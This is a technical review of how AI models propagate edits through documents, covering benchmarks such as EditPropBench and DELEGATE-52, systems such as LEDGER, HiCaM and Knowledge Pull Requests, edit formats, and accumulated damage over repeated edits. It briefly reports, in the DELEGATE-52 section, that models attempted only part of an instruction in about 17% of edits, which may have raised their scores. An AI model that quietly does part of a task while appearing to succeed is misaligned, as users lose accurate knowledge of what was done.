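Correcting a figure and moving a section are both global revisions, but they cause different errors. In the survey report, correcting the figure makes some sentences false, wherever they appear. Every statement about the survey is still true after a section is moved, but many cross-references now point readers to the wrong place.

### Correcting 1,200 to 1,000

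A search for "1,200" finds the figure in section 2, but not "600 of them (50%)" in section 5 or "half" in section 9, which describe the replies. The number of replies hasn't changed, so the new reply rate is

600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%.

Section 5 should now say "600 of them (60%)", and section 9 should say "60%" or "three in five". The model must not change the 600 to 500 to keep the 50%, because the report's figures would then agree with each other but be wrong.

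Other sentences may depend on the figure without containing any number. For example, a statement in section 7 that as many people ignored the survey as answered it would also be wrong, because 400 ignored it and 600 answered. But "30% of those who replied were over 65" would still be right, because it is a share of the 600. A reviser has to know which total each percentage is based on.

*EditPropBench* measures how often models catch such sentences after one fact changes in a synthetic research paper. In one case, the edit cuts a collection from 215 documents to 80, which also makes "medium-scale" and "a few hundred items" wrong. The table shows the share of dependent sentences that Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the five models, updated correctly.

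| How the sentence depends on the fact | Sentences | Editing directly | Planning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the number ("215 documents") | 1,239 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Uses the standard label ("medium-scale") | 226 | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Uses a stock paraphrase ("of intermediate scope") | 168 | 72.6% | 60.1% |
| Describes it freely ("neither tiny nor sprawling") | 274 | 70.1% | 51.5% |

On the two harder kinds together, the five models scored between 14.8% and 70.5%. Find-and-replace scores zero on these by design but about 75% on a mixture that includes the easy kinds, so a single overall score can hide poor performance on the harder ones. When Opus failed, it mostly left the sentence unchanged.

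The best model did worse when it planned first. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that the plan leaves out some of the sentences, but doesn't establish which is right. If omissions are the reason, they matter for any system that lists the passages to change before editing, because a passage missing from the list will probably stay wrong.

The papers in the test are artificial, but the problem is common in real ones. An automatic classifier found that 74 of 199 recent papers on language processing contain qualitative claims that depend on a number.

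### Moving section 6 before section 3

The sections now run 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10. The old section 6 becomes section 3, the old sections 3, 4 and 5 become 4, 5 and 6, and the other six keep their numbers.

| What breaks | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Section references | "See section 4" | Leads to the old section 3, and should say "section 5" |
| Other numbers | Section 6.2 contains Figure 5 | The subsection becomes 3.2, and the figure may need a new number |
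| Definitions | Section 3 defines "active member" and section 6 uses it | Readers meet the term before its definition |
| "Above" and "below" | Section 6 says "as shown above" about a chart in section 5 | The chart is now below |
| Neighbouring sections | Section 7 refers to "the previous section", meaning section 6 | The previous section is now the old section 5 |
| Overview | The introduction lists the topics in order | The order is wrong |

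Even renumbering the references is easy to get wrong. Suppose a program replaces "section 3" with "section 4" throughout, then 4 with 5, 5 with 6, and 6 with 3. Each replacement also changes the results of the one before, so every reference to any of these four sections ends up as "section 3". None of the wrong references looks broken, because the report still has a section 3. To avoid this, the program has to make all four replacements at once.

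Moving the text is the easy part of reorganizing a document. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The agents were fairly reliable at single-step reordering but had difficulty changing a document's hierarchy. On longer tasks within one Word file, the pass rate averaged only 20.3% across all models and harnesses.

### How LEDGER keeps track of links

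Wang and colleagues designed LEDGER to find the passages that an edit affects without giving the model the whole document. It first converts the document to HTML and divides it into sections, paragraphs, figures, tables and equations. For each of these units, it stores a short summary and a list of numbers that represents the summary's meaning. It then adds four kinds of link.

| Link | What it means | How LEDGER finds it |
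|---|---|---|
| Reference | One unit names another, as in "Theorem 2" | A language model extracts the name, and a program confirms that the target exists |
| Dependence | A unit makes no sense without an earlier one | A language model judges whether removing the earlier unit would leave the later one incomplete |
| Containment | A section contains a paragraph | The structure of the document shows it |
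| Relatedness | Two units cover similar topics | The similarity of their summaries is above 0.7 |

If an instruction names a unit to change, such as "Figure 3", LEDGER targets that unit. Otherwise it targets the three units closest in meaning to the instruction. It then adds every unit directly linked to a target, both those the target relies on and those that rely on it.

These units may not all fit in the token budget (1,500 by default), so LEDGER adds them in order of priority until the next one doesn't fit. Targets come first, followed by references, dependence, containment and relatedness. This ranking affects consistency, which fell from about 76% to between 57% and 59% when Wang and colleagues gave every kind of link the same weight.

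After the model makes its changes, LEDGER checks that everything the changed units refer to still exists. It flags units that depend on a changed one if the key terms have changed, and it flags related units whose meanings have diverged. It then rebuilds the links of the changed units.

In the paper's main example, a user strengthens a theorem in a 10,000-token manuscript about hotel pricing. The theorem bounds how far a pricing method can fall short of the best possible result, and the user changes the bound from one that grows with time to a constant. LEDGER retrieves about 1,200 tokens and replaces seven paragraphs, including several elsewhere that cite the theorem. But it also rewrites the proof outline to support the new claim, and nothing in the example shows that the new proof works, so the revised manuscript may be consistent but false.

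### What LEDGER could miss in the survey report

The instruction to correct the figure names no section, so LEDGER would pick three units by their meaning, probably including the right paragraph in section 2. Section 5 depends on that paragraph, because "600 of them" makes no sense without it. But testing every pair of units would take a lot of computation, so LEDGER mainly tests units within 5 to 10 places of each other. Since there may be dozens of paragraphs between sections 2 and 5, the two passages may be connected only by a relatedness link, which has the lowest priority.

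"Half" in section 9 is even harder to find. It depends on section 5, which depends on section 2, so it is two links from the target, and LEDGER retrieves only passages one link away. The check on key terms could still flag section 9 once section 5 has changed, but only if LEDGER treated a new percentage as a changed term and already had a link between the two sections. If section 9 said "half replied (see section 5)", the link would be explicit and much easier to find.

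For the move, LEDGER would retrieve paragraphs that refer to section 6, because the instruction names it. But it would miss a paragraph in section 8 that contains "see section 4", which also needs to change but has no link to section 6. The reference check would miss it too, because it covers only changed units and tests only whether the target exists. Section 4 does exist, but it is now the wrong section.

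LEDGER could also miss the misplaced definition, because it looks for dependence only on earlier units. Once section 6 comes before section 3, rebuilding the links would drop the link to the definition instead of reporting the problem. A program could easily check for this by listing, before the old links are deleted, every unit that now comes before something it depends on.

### LEDGER's results

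Wang and colleagues tested LEDGER with six models from 2025: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.2. For comparison, they also gave the same models the whole document. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Measure | Whole document | LEDGER |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Valid references | 64.3% | 76.7% |
| Edit quality | 67.1% | 77.1% |
| Meets all criteria | 41.0% | 78.1% |

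With LEDGER, consistency was 86% for chains of three to five dependent edits but only 54% for reorganisation, which includes splitting and merging sections. Such edits were also harder than local ones in tests of repeated editing. The paper gives no whole-document scores by type of edit, so LEDGER's effect on reorganisation is unclear.

The links do seem to improve consistency, which was 63.5% with containment links alone. Adding relatedness raised it to 66.1%, dependence to 70.8%, and references to 76.5%. The largest gain came from explicit references, which are the easiest links to find. They were probably even easier to find in the test documents than in real ones, because a program wrote them from templates such as "as shown in Figure X".

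However, several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The main text lists 880 test cases by type but gives a total of 1,900. A footnote refers readers to the appendix for the full breakdown. The table there adds up to 1,900, but it includes 780 scalability tests, and the appendix describes only 200 of these. Counting only those 200 would make the total 1,320.

The pass rate, in the last row of the table, is also too high. A case must meet every criterion to pass, so the pass rate can't exceed the rate for any single criterion if they all cover the same cases. With LEDGER, it exceeds all three. The scores may cover different sets of cases, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

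The comparison with the whole-document method has a more serious problem. That method reportedly used an average of 1,822 tokens per edit, a count meant to include the text the model received, but even the smallest test documents have about 5,000 tokens. Either the models didn't receive the whole document or the count is wrong. Wang and colleagues also say that this method changed only the targeted section, so it would fail any case that needed an update elsewhere. Tracking links plausibly helps, but 20 points is not a reliable estimate of how much.

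### Following consequences from one entity to the next

*HiCaM* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tracks people and things instead of document units. In one example, a user wants Captain Delmar to control his aunt's estate. This strains his relationship with his aunt, so he visits her less often and therefore sees less of Arabella Mason. A model that changes only who controls the estate leaves Delmar's later meetings with Mason in place.

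HiCaM has a language model list the most important entities in the request and describe how each should change, then keeps the top five. To avoid changing unrelated passages, it builds a summary tree, which divides the text into passages about those entities and summarises each one. To find indirect consequences, it also builds a graph of causal links between entities, such as "causes" or "depends on", by merging graphs from different parts of the text. The model uses the tree and the graph to suggest a change for each passage that needs one, then writes the new text.

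The test texts included stories, government reports, research papers and meeting transcripts. GPT-4o compared each HiCaM revision with one the same model made without HiCaM, then repeated the comparison with the order swapped. HiCaM's average win rate was 64.4% when GPT-4o made the revisions, 69.0% with GPT-4o mini, 65.3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 65.9% with QwQ-32B. HiCaM required two to three times the resources of ordinary generation.

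In a separate test, removing the causal graph lowered the average win rate from 68.5% to 57.8%. But the graph made almost no difference on government reports, which are probably the closest match to the survey report. The win rate there was 68.8% with the graph and 68.5% without it. The judge scored faithfulness, coherence and fluency together, so a win doesn't show that HiCaM found every passage that had to change.

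In principle, a causal graph suits the survey correction better than a search that follows only one link, because it could connect the number of people surveyed to the reply rate, and the reply rate to the word "half". But HiCaM would have to treat the reply rate as an entity and keep it among the top five.

### Adding new knowledge section by section

*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) starts from new sources instead of an instruction. The name comes from the pull request, a proposed change to a program that other developers can review before accepting it.

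The system breaks the sources and the existing document into claims, short factual statements that make sense on their own. It then labels each claim from the sources as already covered, in conflict with the document, or absent from it. It assigns the relevant absent claims to sections and rewrites only those sections, while conflicting claims go to a person for review. It produces a log that lists new facts separately from changes to the wording.

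In one test, the system updated English Wikipedia articles with facts from their versions in other languages. Martin and Van Durme compared it with two simpler methods, and all three ran on Qwen3.5-27B.

| Method | Claims that the sources support | Original claims kept | New claims added | Separate changes to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting from the source text | 83.7% | 94.6% | 71.6% | 14.7 |
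| Rewriting from unfiltered claims | 85.3% | 94.3% | 78.6% | 25.3 |
| Knowledge Pull Requests | 87.8% | 95.0% | 89.1% | 11.2 |

Models correctly answered 69.2% of questions about the foreign-language material when they used the revised articles, up from 29.5% with the originals. Their accuracy on questions about the original English content fell from 92.0% to 87.7%, and the simpler methods caused similar losses.

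The second test involved updating research reports with new documents. The system added 57% to 68% of the new facts, depending on the version of the test, while rewriting from source text added 43% to 63% and starting from scratch added 22% to 33%. But the system's reports grew to 4.7 times their original length, and reviewers would have had to approve 20.5 separate changes, compared with 12.5 for rewriting from source text.

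This method is good at controlling what enters a document, but it doesn't find the other passages that a change affects. In the case of the survey correction, "The survey went to 1,000 people" contradicts the existing report, so the system would label it a conflict. In the experiments, which had no human reviewers, the system left such claims out. If a reviewer approved the correction, the system would presumably rewrite section 2. Sections 5 and 9 would stay as they were, because neither receives a new claim.

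### Why code is easier to update

A programmer who renames a function can have an editor find and update every use of it. If the old name remains somewhere, a test or the compiler will usually reveal it. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) describes collections of coding tasks that check changes across many files in these ways.

These tools work only for links that the programming language defines. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) studies changes in which a programmer renames a whole concept. In one, the developers of Apache Flink, a data-processing program, changed "join hint" to "query hint" in 24 names across 39 files. A code editor can rename each item safely, but only one at a time, and someone has to know which other names belong to the same concept. If a programmer forgets one, the program still runs, because the old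 name, like "half" in section 9, is wrong but breaks no rule.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, renamed 6 of the 24 items when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Bellur and colleagues' system renamed 19. Their system infers a written rule from the programmer's first change, suggests further changes and narrows the rule whenever the programmer rejects a suggestion. The editor's rename tool then makes the approved changes, so the language model finds the related names but doesn't rewrite the code. Without the programmer's feedback, the share of correct suggestions fell to a quarter.

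### Checks that prose can borrow

Several of these protections have a fairly close equivalent in prose.

| In code | In prose | What it catches in the survey report |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a name | Attach a permanent label to each section and let a program fill in its number | "See section 4" |
| Compiler errors | List references whose target no longer exists | A reference to a deleted section |
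| Defining a name before using it | Compare the place where a term first appears with its definition | "Active member" |
| Tests | Store the two totals and recalculate the percentage | "50%" |
| Comparing versions | Confirm that passages outside the edit are unchanged | An accidental change in section 8 |

Labels are probably the most useful of these for moving sections. Word and LaTeX, a typesetting system common in science, both support them. If every reference uses a label, the program can renumber the whole report without a language model. Labels don't help with phrases like "as shown above", but an editor can search for words such as "above", "below", "previous" and "next" and read the short list of results.

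A program that checks terms needs a list of each term's accepted forms. Wang and colleagues give the example of a company that a document calls "Microsoft", "MS" and "MSFT". The program can find all three once someone has listed them, but it can't easily tell whether "the company" means Microsoft or a competitor.

Jiang and colleagues show that programs can check much of this reliably. Their programs test whether the text has the right structure, contains required words, and leaves unchanged the parts that should stay the same. The results agreed with a human reviewer's in 122 of 128 cases, and the programs detected 174 of 180 deliberate faults. But the researchers wrote these checks for tasks whose correct result they already knew. An ordinary user would have to write down in advance that "half" depends on the reply rate.

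When nobody has recorded the link, making several independent attempts can help. Kikuta had models revise the same record several times in parallel and then choose the best version. Choosing among three attempts raised the share of fully correct revisions by 2.2 to 9.7 points. Keeping only the changes that appeared in all five attempts did much worse than a single attempt, because some attempts included necessary changes that others missed. For the survey report, an editor could therefore check every passage that changed in any attempt, such as a sentence where only one version in five changes "half" to "60%".

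## Rewriting the whole text or changing only part of it

Once a model has worked out that "50%" should become "60%", it has to update the file without damaging anything else. It can output the whole document again (full regeneration) or write an instruction that a program applies to the stored text (a targeted edit).

### The same change in five formats

Suppose a file contains these three lines, and a user wants to change 1,200 to 1,000:

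```
The survey went to 1,200 people.
Of these, 600 (50%) replied.
A pilot study had tested the questions.
```

With full regeneration, the model writes all three lines again and the program overwrites the old file.

With find and replace, the model writes the old words and the new ones:

```
Find:     went to 1,200 people
Replace:  went to 1,000 people
```

Quoting a number with a few of the words around it is safer than quoting it alone, because replacing "1,200" with "1,000" would also change "11,200" to "11,000".

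A unified diff, the standard patch format among programmers, has line numbers and usually some unchanged text:

```
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
-The survey went to 1,200 people.
+The survey went to 1,000 people.
 Of these, 600 (50%) replied.
```

The header means the patch covers two lines starting at line 1, both before and after the change. The minus sign marks a line to remove, and the plus sign marks a line to add. The last line is context, which helps the program confirm the location. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) describes a simpler format that uses only line numbers, such as "replace lines 4–6".

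An edit to a named span requires a label for the number being changed. The model writes only "set sample_size to 1,000". The program has a record that this label covers characters 20 to 24 of line 1, so it replaces those five characters.

A program can also move blocks. The pilot study came before the survey, so the user might want the third line first. The model writes "move line 3 before line 1", and never has to write the words in that line. (Diab's cursor actions are another format.)

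Each format has its own weaknesses. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used a program rather than a model to write 97 known edits in several formats. Find and replace failed on 11 of them, always because the old text appeared in more than one place. The published rates imply that six of these failures were among the 31 edits to prose. Unified diffs never failed, but they used an average of 68 tokens per edit, compared with 48 for find and replace.

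Unified diffs seem harder for language models to write. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports that accuracy drops significantly with this format and suggests that the unchanged context lines confuse the model. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) also found that find and replace generally did better, although some models scored close to zero with it.

### The cost of copying

When a 10,000-token document needs three short changes, a model that regenerates the whole text writes about 10,000 tokens. Three find-and-replace edits take 240 tokens, about 42 times fewer, if each uses 25 tokens for the old text, 25 for the new text and 30 for the command. The model has to read the document in both cases.

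Regeneration also carries more risk. If the model copied each token correctly with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, the probability of an exact copy would be

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

These figures are illustrative rather than measured. At the same accuracy, the model would correctly copy all 75 tokens of old text for the three edits more than 99% of the time. If it made a mistake, the copied text would usually match nothing in the file and produce an error message. A mistake in a regenerated document can be a silent error, a wrong change that looks plausible and raises no warning.

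Some real models copy much better than this. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, tested changes to single values in configuration files for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. Most of the changes were to one file of about 9,300 tokens. When Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the whole file, it changed only the intended line in 96.9% of 415 runs. If errors were independent, that would be about one error in 300,000 tokens, so for this model and this file, the error rate would be roughly 30 times lower than 0.9999 implies. But the errors weren't independent. The ten runs that got the content wrong came from only six of the 83 tasks, and the same request succeeded on other attempts.

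Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, got only 2.4% of its rewrites right. Davineni attributes this to the model reformatting the file, but truncated output may be another reason. Sonnet 5 also scored 2.4% in an early run because a limit on output length had cut its files short. Davineni raised the limit for the final runs, but the identical score makes it worth checking whether Gemini's files were complete.

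Models do worse when they have to find a passage and stop copying at the right place. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages exactly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 56% of contract clauses. Some models changed a character mid-passage, such as making a capital P lowercase, and others copied past the end. Extra training on the task raised Qwen3-8B's score on contracts from 16.3% to 96.5%, so most of its failures probably came from misjudging where passages started or ended, or from the required output format, not from an inability to copy.

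With prose, a model may also rewrite sentences that nobody asked it to change, as GPT-4.1 did in Sabharwal and colleagues' tests.

### Edits that land in the wrong place

A targeted edit can also cause a silent error if the program applies it in the wrong place and reports success. Davineni had Sonnet 5 write 415 unified diffs for the same configuration changes, then applied them with stricter and more lenient programs.

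| How the program places the diff | Correct | Wrong, with no error message |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers and text must both match | 2.7% | 0% |
| By content, ignoring line numbers | 67.5% | 0% |
| GNU patch, a standard tool, on a lenient setting | 82.4% | 14.0% |
| The same, also ignoring differences in spacing | 76.1% | 20.2% |

The programs rejected the rest. Most of the strict rejections were due to wrong line numbers, so the 2.7% is a poor measure of how often the model wrote the right change. The paper's table shows that the 14.0% is a share of all 415 diffs, although the paper describes it as a share of those that GNU patch applied. The share of applied diffs is 14.5%.

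The test file, which was the one edited in about 80 of the 83 tasks, made such errors unusually likely. It describes many similar services, and a line such as "cpu: 100m" can appear in several of them, so a diff with little context can match more than one place. Tables, forms and contracts also often repeat whole lines, though ordinary prose seldom does.

Davineni's program, which edits named spans, was right in all 415 runs. However, it was given the correct resource, field and value directly, while Sonnet 5 had to work from a description in English. The result shows that the program can replace the right characters once it is given the target, but it doesn't show that a model would name the right target. In a separate test with awkward files, the program refused most of the edits it should have, but it changed the wrong line when a value was an alias (a reference to a value elsewhere in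 the file).

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi first wrote the correct result of each edit, then expressed the edit in several formats, and then changed the file before applying the edit, for example by adding a line above the target or changing the indentation.

| How the program finds the place | Correct after the file changed | Wrong, with no error message |
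|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers only | 0% | 99.1% |

The last row is true almost by definition, because adding a line near the top of a file changes the number of every line below it. The study doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. One common cause is an earlier edit in the same batch, and a program can avoid the problem by applying the edits from the bottom of the file upwards or by renumbering the lines after each edit.

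Names can be ambiguous too. Edits that identified a function only by name changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in files that hadn't changed, because two functions had the same name. The same problem can occur in a report with several headings called "Summary".

The zeros in the table also depend on the program refusing to make an edit when the old text appears twice. When Althoubi let it take the first match instead, about 2% of edits changed the wrong place. Approximate matching was much riskier for edits split into several parts, each of which quotes less text, and 39.3% of these went wrong without producing an error.

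Althoubi's remedy is a program that refuses an edit whenever its location is in doubt. It requires a minimum amount of quoted text and looks for a single match that is exact or differs only in spacing. If there is none, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 above the next best. The program made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching alone. The lower rate is usually acceptable because a refused edit only requires another attempt, while a misplaced one may stay in the document permanently.

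GNU patch misplaced 14% of the diffs in Davineni's study and none in Althoubi's. A model wrote Davineni's diffs, often with no context, and Davineni applied them with a more lenient setting to a more repetitive file. A program wrote Althoubi's diffs, with correct context. Althoubi tried only nine edits written by a real model, so Davineni's result is probably closer to what happens when a model writes the diffs.

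### Accepting an edit only if the document compiles

An edit can land in the right place and still break the document. Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, describes a tool for papers written in LaTeX, which has to compile a source file into a PDF. The model sees the source with numbered lines and can replace one range of up to 40 lines. The program makes the change, compiles the paper, and keeps the new version only if three things are true:

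- LaTeX reports no serious error.
- Every citation already appears in the document or its reference records.
- Every number among the results appears in the log of the experiment.

Otherwise it restores the last version that passed. It has to read LaTeX's error log, because LaTeX often produces a PDF even after an error.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short artificial papers, which gave 192 cases. PatchWrite preserved an unrelated sentence about a network's "12 layers" in all 192, and rewriting the whole section preserved it in none. But scripts made these repairs, and Yang wrote the rewriting script to always change 12 to 16, so the comparison doesn't show how often a model would make such a change. The rewritten versions also passed the check on citations and numbers, which means the sentence survived under PatchWrite because the edit was smaller, not because of the checks.

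In the more informative test, which used real models, Qwen3.7-plus wrote an acceptable edit in 75% of cases. In the other 25%, it tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format doesn't allow. When Yang added an instruction to turn the line into a comment instead, the program accepted every edit. With the improved instructions, Kimi K2.6 wrote an acceptable edit in 87.5% of cases, and most of its failures had a different cause. In normal use, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section when an edit fails, which brings back the risk it was built to avoid.

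Accepted edits can still be wrong. In one case, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one that supported a different claim. PatchWrite wouldn't flag an outdated "half" in section 9 of the survey report, because the word contains no digits and the paper compiles. It might also reject the correct "60%" if the log contained only the number of people surveyed and the number of replies.

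### When to edit and when to rewrite

Targeted edits leave the rest of the text unchanged, including statements that have become false, such as "50%" and "half" in the survey report. In full regeneration, the model writes every sentence again, so it can correct these errors, though it may not.

Sending several edits together can solve part of this problem, though the model still has to find the lines that depend on the first change. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a format in which a single response can finish renaming a parameter, update two later lines, and update another file that uses it. The editor stores the later edits and shows the next one as soon as the programmer accepts the first.

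Find and replace saves no tokens over regeneration once about half of a document changes, because the model has to write both the old and the new text. Moving a 2,000-token section this way takes about 4,000 tokens, because the model quotes the section once to delete it and writes it again to insert it. A move command might take 20 tokens, but it can't merge two sections that make overlapping arguments, because the model has to write the combined version.

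*SWE-Edit* (2026) makes a similar distinction for code. Find and replace takes little compute for local changes but fails on small differences in spacing. Rewriting the whole file handles complex restructuring better, but for long files it takes a lot of compute and is prone to errors. *SWE-Edit* therefore trains a model to choose between the two methods for each edit.

Small edits aren't always easier for a model to write. In *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), a model trained on sequences of edits did much worse than one trained to write whole files of app code. The paper also cites tests from Aider, a coding tool, in which diff formats used fewer tokens but produced more edits that the tool couldn't apply, especially with weaker models.

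A mixture of methods makes the most sense for the survey report. Targeted edits can correct the figures, a program can move section 6, and the model can regenerate any section whose argument has to change.

### Editing tools in current assistants

The main coding agents find the place to edit by its text. Anthropic's Claude Code requires a single exact match, unless the model sets an option to replace every occurrence. Google's *File system tools reference* describes the same rule and option for Gemini CLI, which also has a tool that overwrites a whole file. Replacing every occurrence is convenient for changing a name, but when the text is a number, it can also change unrelated figures that happen to match. If the survey report also gave a printing cost of €1,200, the correction would change that too.

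If a file changes after the model reads it, Claude Code can still apply an edit as long as the text to be replaced appears verbatim in exactly one place in the current file. It then notifies the model that the file contains other changes. Anthropic's text editor tool, for developers who build their own software, inserts new text after a given line number, so it is more likely to put text in the wrong place if the line numbers have changed.

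OpenAI's patch tool can create, update and delete files. Its patches locate each change by the surrounding text instead of line numbers. OpenAI advises developers to encourage small, focused changes and lets them decide whether one failed patch should undo the rest. Undoing everything is safer when corrections depend on each other, as with "1,000" and "60%".

In ChatGPT, drafts can appear in writing blocks, where the user can edit the text directly or select a part to change, according to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*. An earlier feature, canvas, relied more on the model to choose how much to change. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* reports that the company trained GPT-4o to decide between targeted edits and full rewrites. Users have asked for canvas back, but a reply in the forum thread *Canvas again* gives no timeline for a successor.

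Microsoft's Copilot edits documents directly in Word. Hendrich (2026) announced in *Copilot in Word* that it could track changes word by word, manage comments, and insert and update tables of contents. Microsoft (2026) gives early June 2026 as the start of general availability. Microsoft's support page *Edit with Copilot in Word* still lists comments as a limitation and warns that editing a paragraph may delete a comment attached to it. Users can undo Copilot's changes or return to an earlier version. Tracked changes make unwanted edits easy to see, and an updated table of contents would show the new order after section 6 moves. Neither would correct a hand-typed "see section 4".

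## Damage that builds up when a document is edited many times

A tool that edits a file correctly once can still ruin it over a few months of use, because working documents go through dozens of edits. An unnoticed error stays in the file, and the model treats it as correct in the next edit. DELEGATE-52, a test released by Microsoft researchers in April 2026, measures how much of a document remains intact after a long series of edits when nobody checks the work between edits.

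### How DELEGATE-52 works

DELEGATE-52 pairs every edit with its inverse. A model that carries out both perfectly ends up with the document it started from, so the original serves as the correct version to compare its output with. This avoids having experts write correct versions for thousands of edits, which would be very expensive.

If s is the original document and M is the model, one round trip consists of two edits:

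t = M(s; forward instruction), ŝ = M(t; backward instruction).

The reconstruction score is the similarity between s and ŝ, from 0% to 100%. The next round trip starts from ŝ with another pair of instructions, but the test still compares its result with the original s. Ten round trips make 20 edits. Each edit takes place in a new session, so the model sees only the current files and one instruction.

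In one pair of instructions, the forward instruction is to split an accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the backward instruction is to merge those files back into one ledger. To split the ledger, the model has to assign each entry to a category and copy its date, description and amount. If it leaves a taxi fare out of every file, the merge can't restore it. If it copies $1,540 as $1,450, the merged ledger contains the wrong amount, and the next round trip starts from that ledger. The ledger still looks tidy after either mistake. When a merge could not otherwise restore the original order, the instructions require the model to record that order.

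Comparing the two ledgers character by character would penalise harmless changes in spacing and barely penalise the swapped digits. The researchers therefore wrote a parser for each of the 52 domains, which include accounting, recipes, chess games, music notation and crystallography. A parser is a program that breaks a document into its elements, such as ledger entries or recipe steps, so that another program can compare them. To check the scoring, they deleted K of a document's N blocks and confirmed that the score fell to 1 − K/N or lower.

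Language models worked poorly as judges, although using one would have been much easier. Over nearly 10,000 outputs, GPT 5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the parsers' scores. The correlation fell to 0.47 among outputs about as long as the original, where the errors are harder to spot. Such judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

The full test has 310 sets of files and 2,125 pairs of instructions, or about seven pairs per set. The documents to edit come from real sources and are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are files on a related topic that it doesn't need.

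Because every edit must be reversible, the test leaves out requests such as "improve the style", which have no single inverse. A model can also score well without doing everything it was told. A judge that checked 12,409 edits found that the models had attempted only part of the instruction in 16.7% of them. A partial edit is usually easier to reverse, so these edits may have raised the scores.

### Scores after 20 edits

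The test covered 19 models. In the table, a large failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure | Share of all losses from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 60.7% | 83.4% |
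| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT 4o | 14.7% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content, which is a lot for a ledger. But OpenAI's score rose by almost 57 points in 16 months, from the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to GPT 5.4 in March 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better still.

Results varied widely between domains. Python code lost less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026). In single round trips with GPT 5.2, science and engineering documents scored 97.3%, while everyday documents such as calendars scored 89.9%. Repetitive documents did slightly better, and those closest to ordinary prose did slightly worse. Reports are mostly prose, so the Python result is a poor guide to how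 a report would fare.

### Few failures, but large ones

GPT 5.4 had a large failure in 55.2% of its runs and got through all 20 edits without one in the rest. Averaged over all runs, it lost about 26 points to large failures and 6 to everything else, so the runs with a large failure must have lost an average of about 48 points that way. A user would typically get back either a document in fairly good condition or one with a big part missing or wrong. An average score of 71.5% is therefore misleading if it is taken to mean that every document gradually gets worse.

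When failures are rare and large, a sample of good edits gives a reviewer little assurance about the next one. Sampling a few pages would be enough to estimate the damage if errors were small and evenly spread. A sudden loss of 10% or more should still be fairly easy to catch with a program that compares each version with the last.

It is easier to catch when content disappears than when it changes. The researchers separated the two by counting elements. If the original has n elements and the result has m, then

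coverage = min(m/n, 1), deletion = 1 − coverage, corruption = coverage − score.

If a model returns 95 of a ledger's 100 entries and scores 80%, deletion accounts for 5 points of the 20-point loss and corruption for 15. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which mostly returned the right number of entries but with errors in them.

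The method somewhat exaggerates corruption, because if a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the whole loss is classified as corruption. A separate analysis labelled individual failures by type and found a narrower range, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT 4o. Deletion made up a larger share for GPT 4o than for Claude Opus 4.6 by both methods.

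In 14,973 single round trips, GPT 5.2 scored lower on tasks that involved splitting and merging, classifying items or knowledge of a file format, and higher on local edits such as changing strings of text. The ledger task combines splitting, merging and classifying. But the strongest correlation, for splitting and merging, was only −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. Scores differed more visibly with the number of operations, averaging 94.0% for tasks with one operation and 82.6% for tasks with five.

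### Longer documents and irrelevant files

To isolate the effect of document size, the researchers made smaller versions of roughly 10,000-token documents from five domains and gave GPT 5.4 the same instructions at every size, without distractors.

| Size of document | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 tokens | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
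| 6,000 tokens | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

A 10,000-token document, which is only about 7,500 words, lost 40% of its content. After two edits, documents of different sizes score about the same, and the 6,000-token documents score best, so a test with only two edits would miss most of the effect of size.

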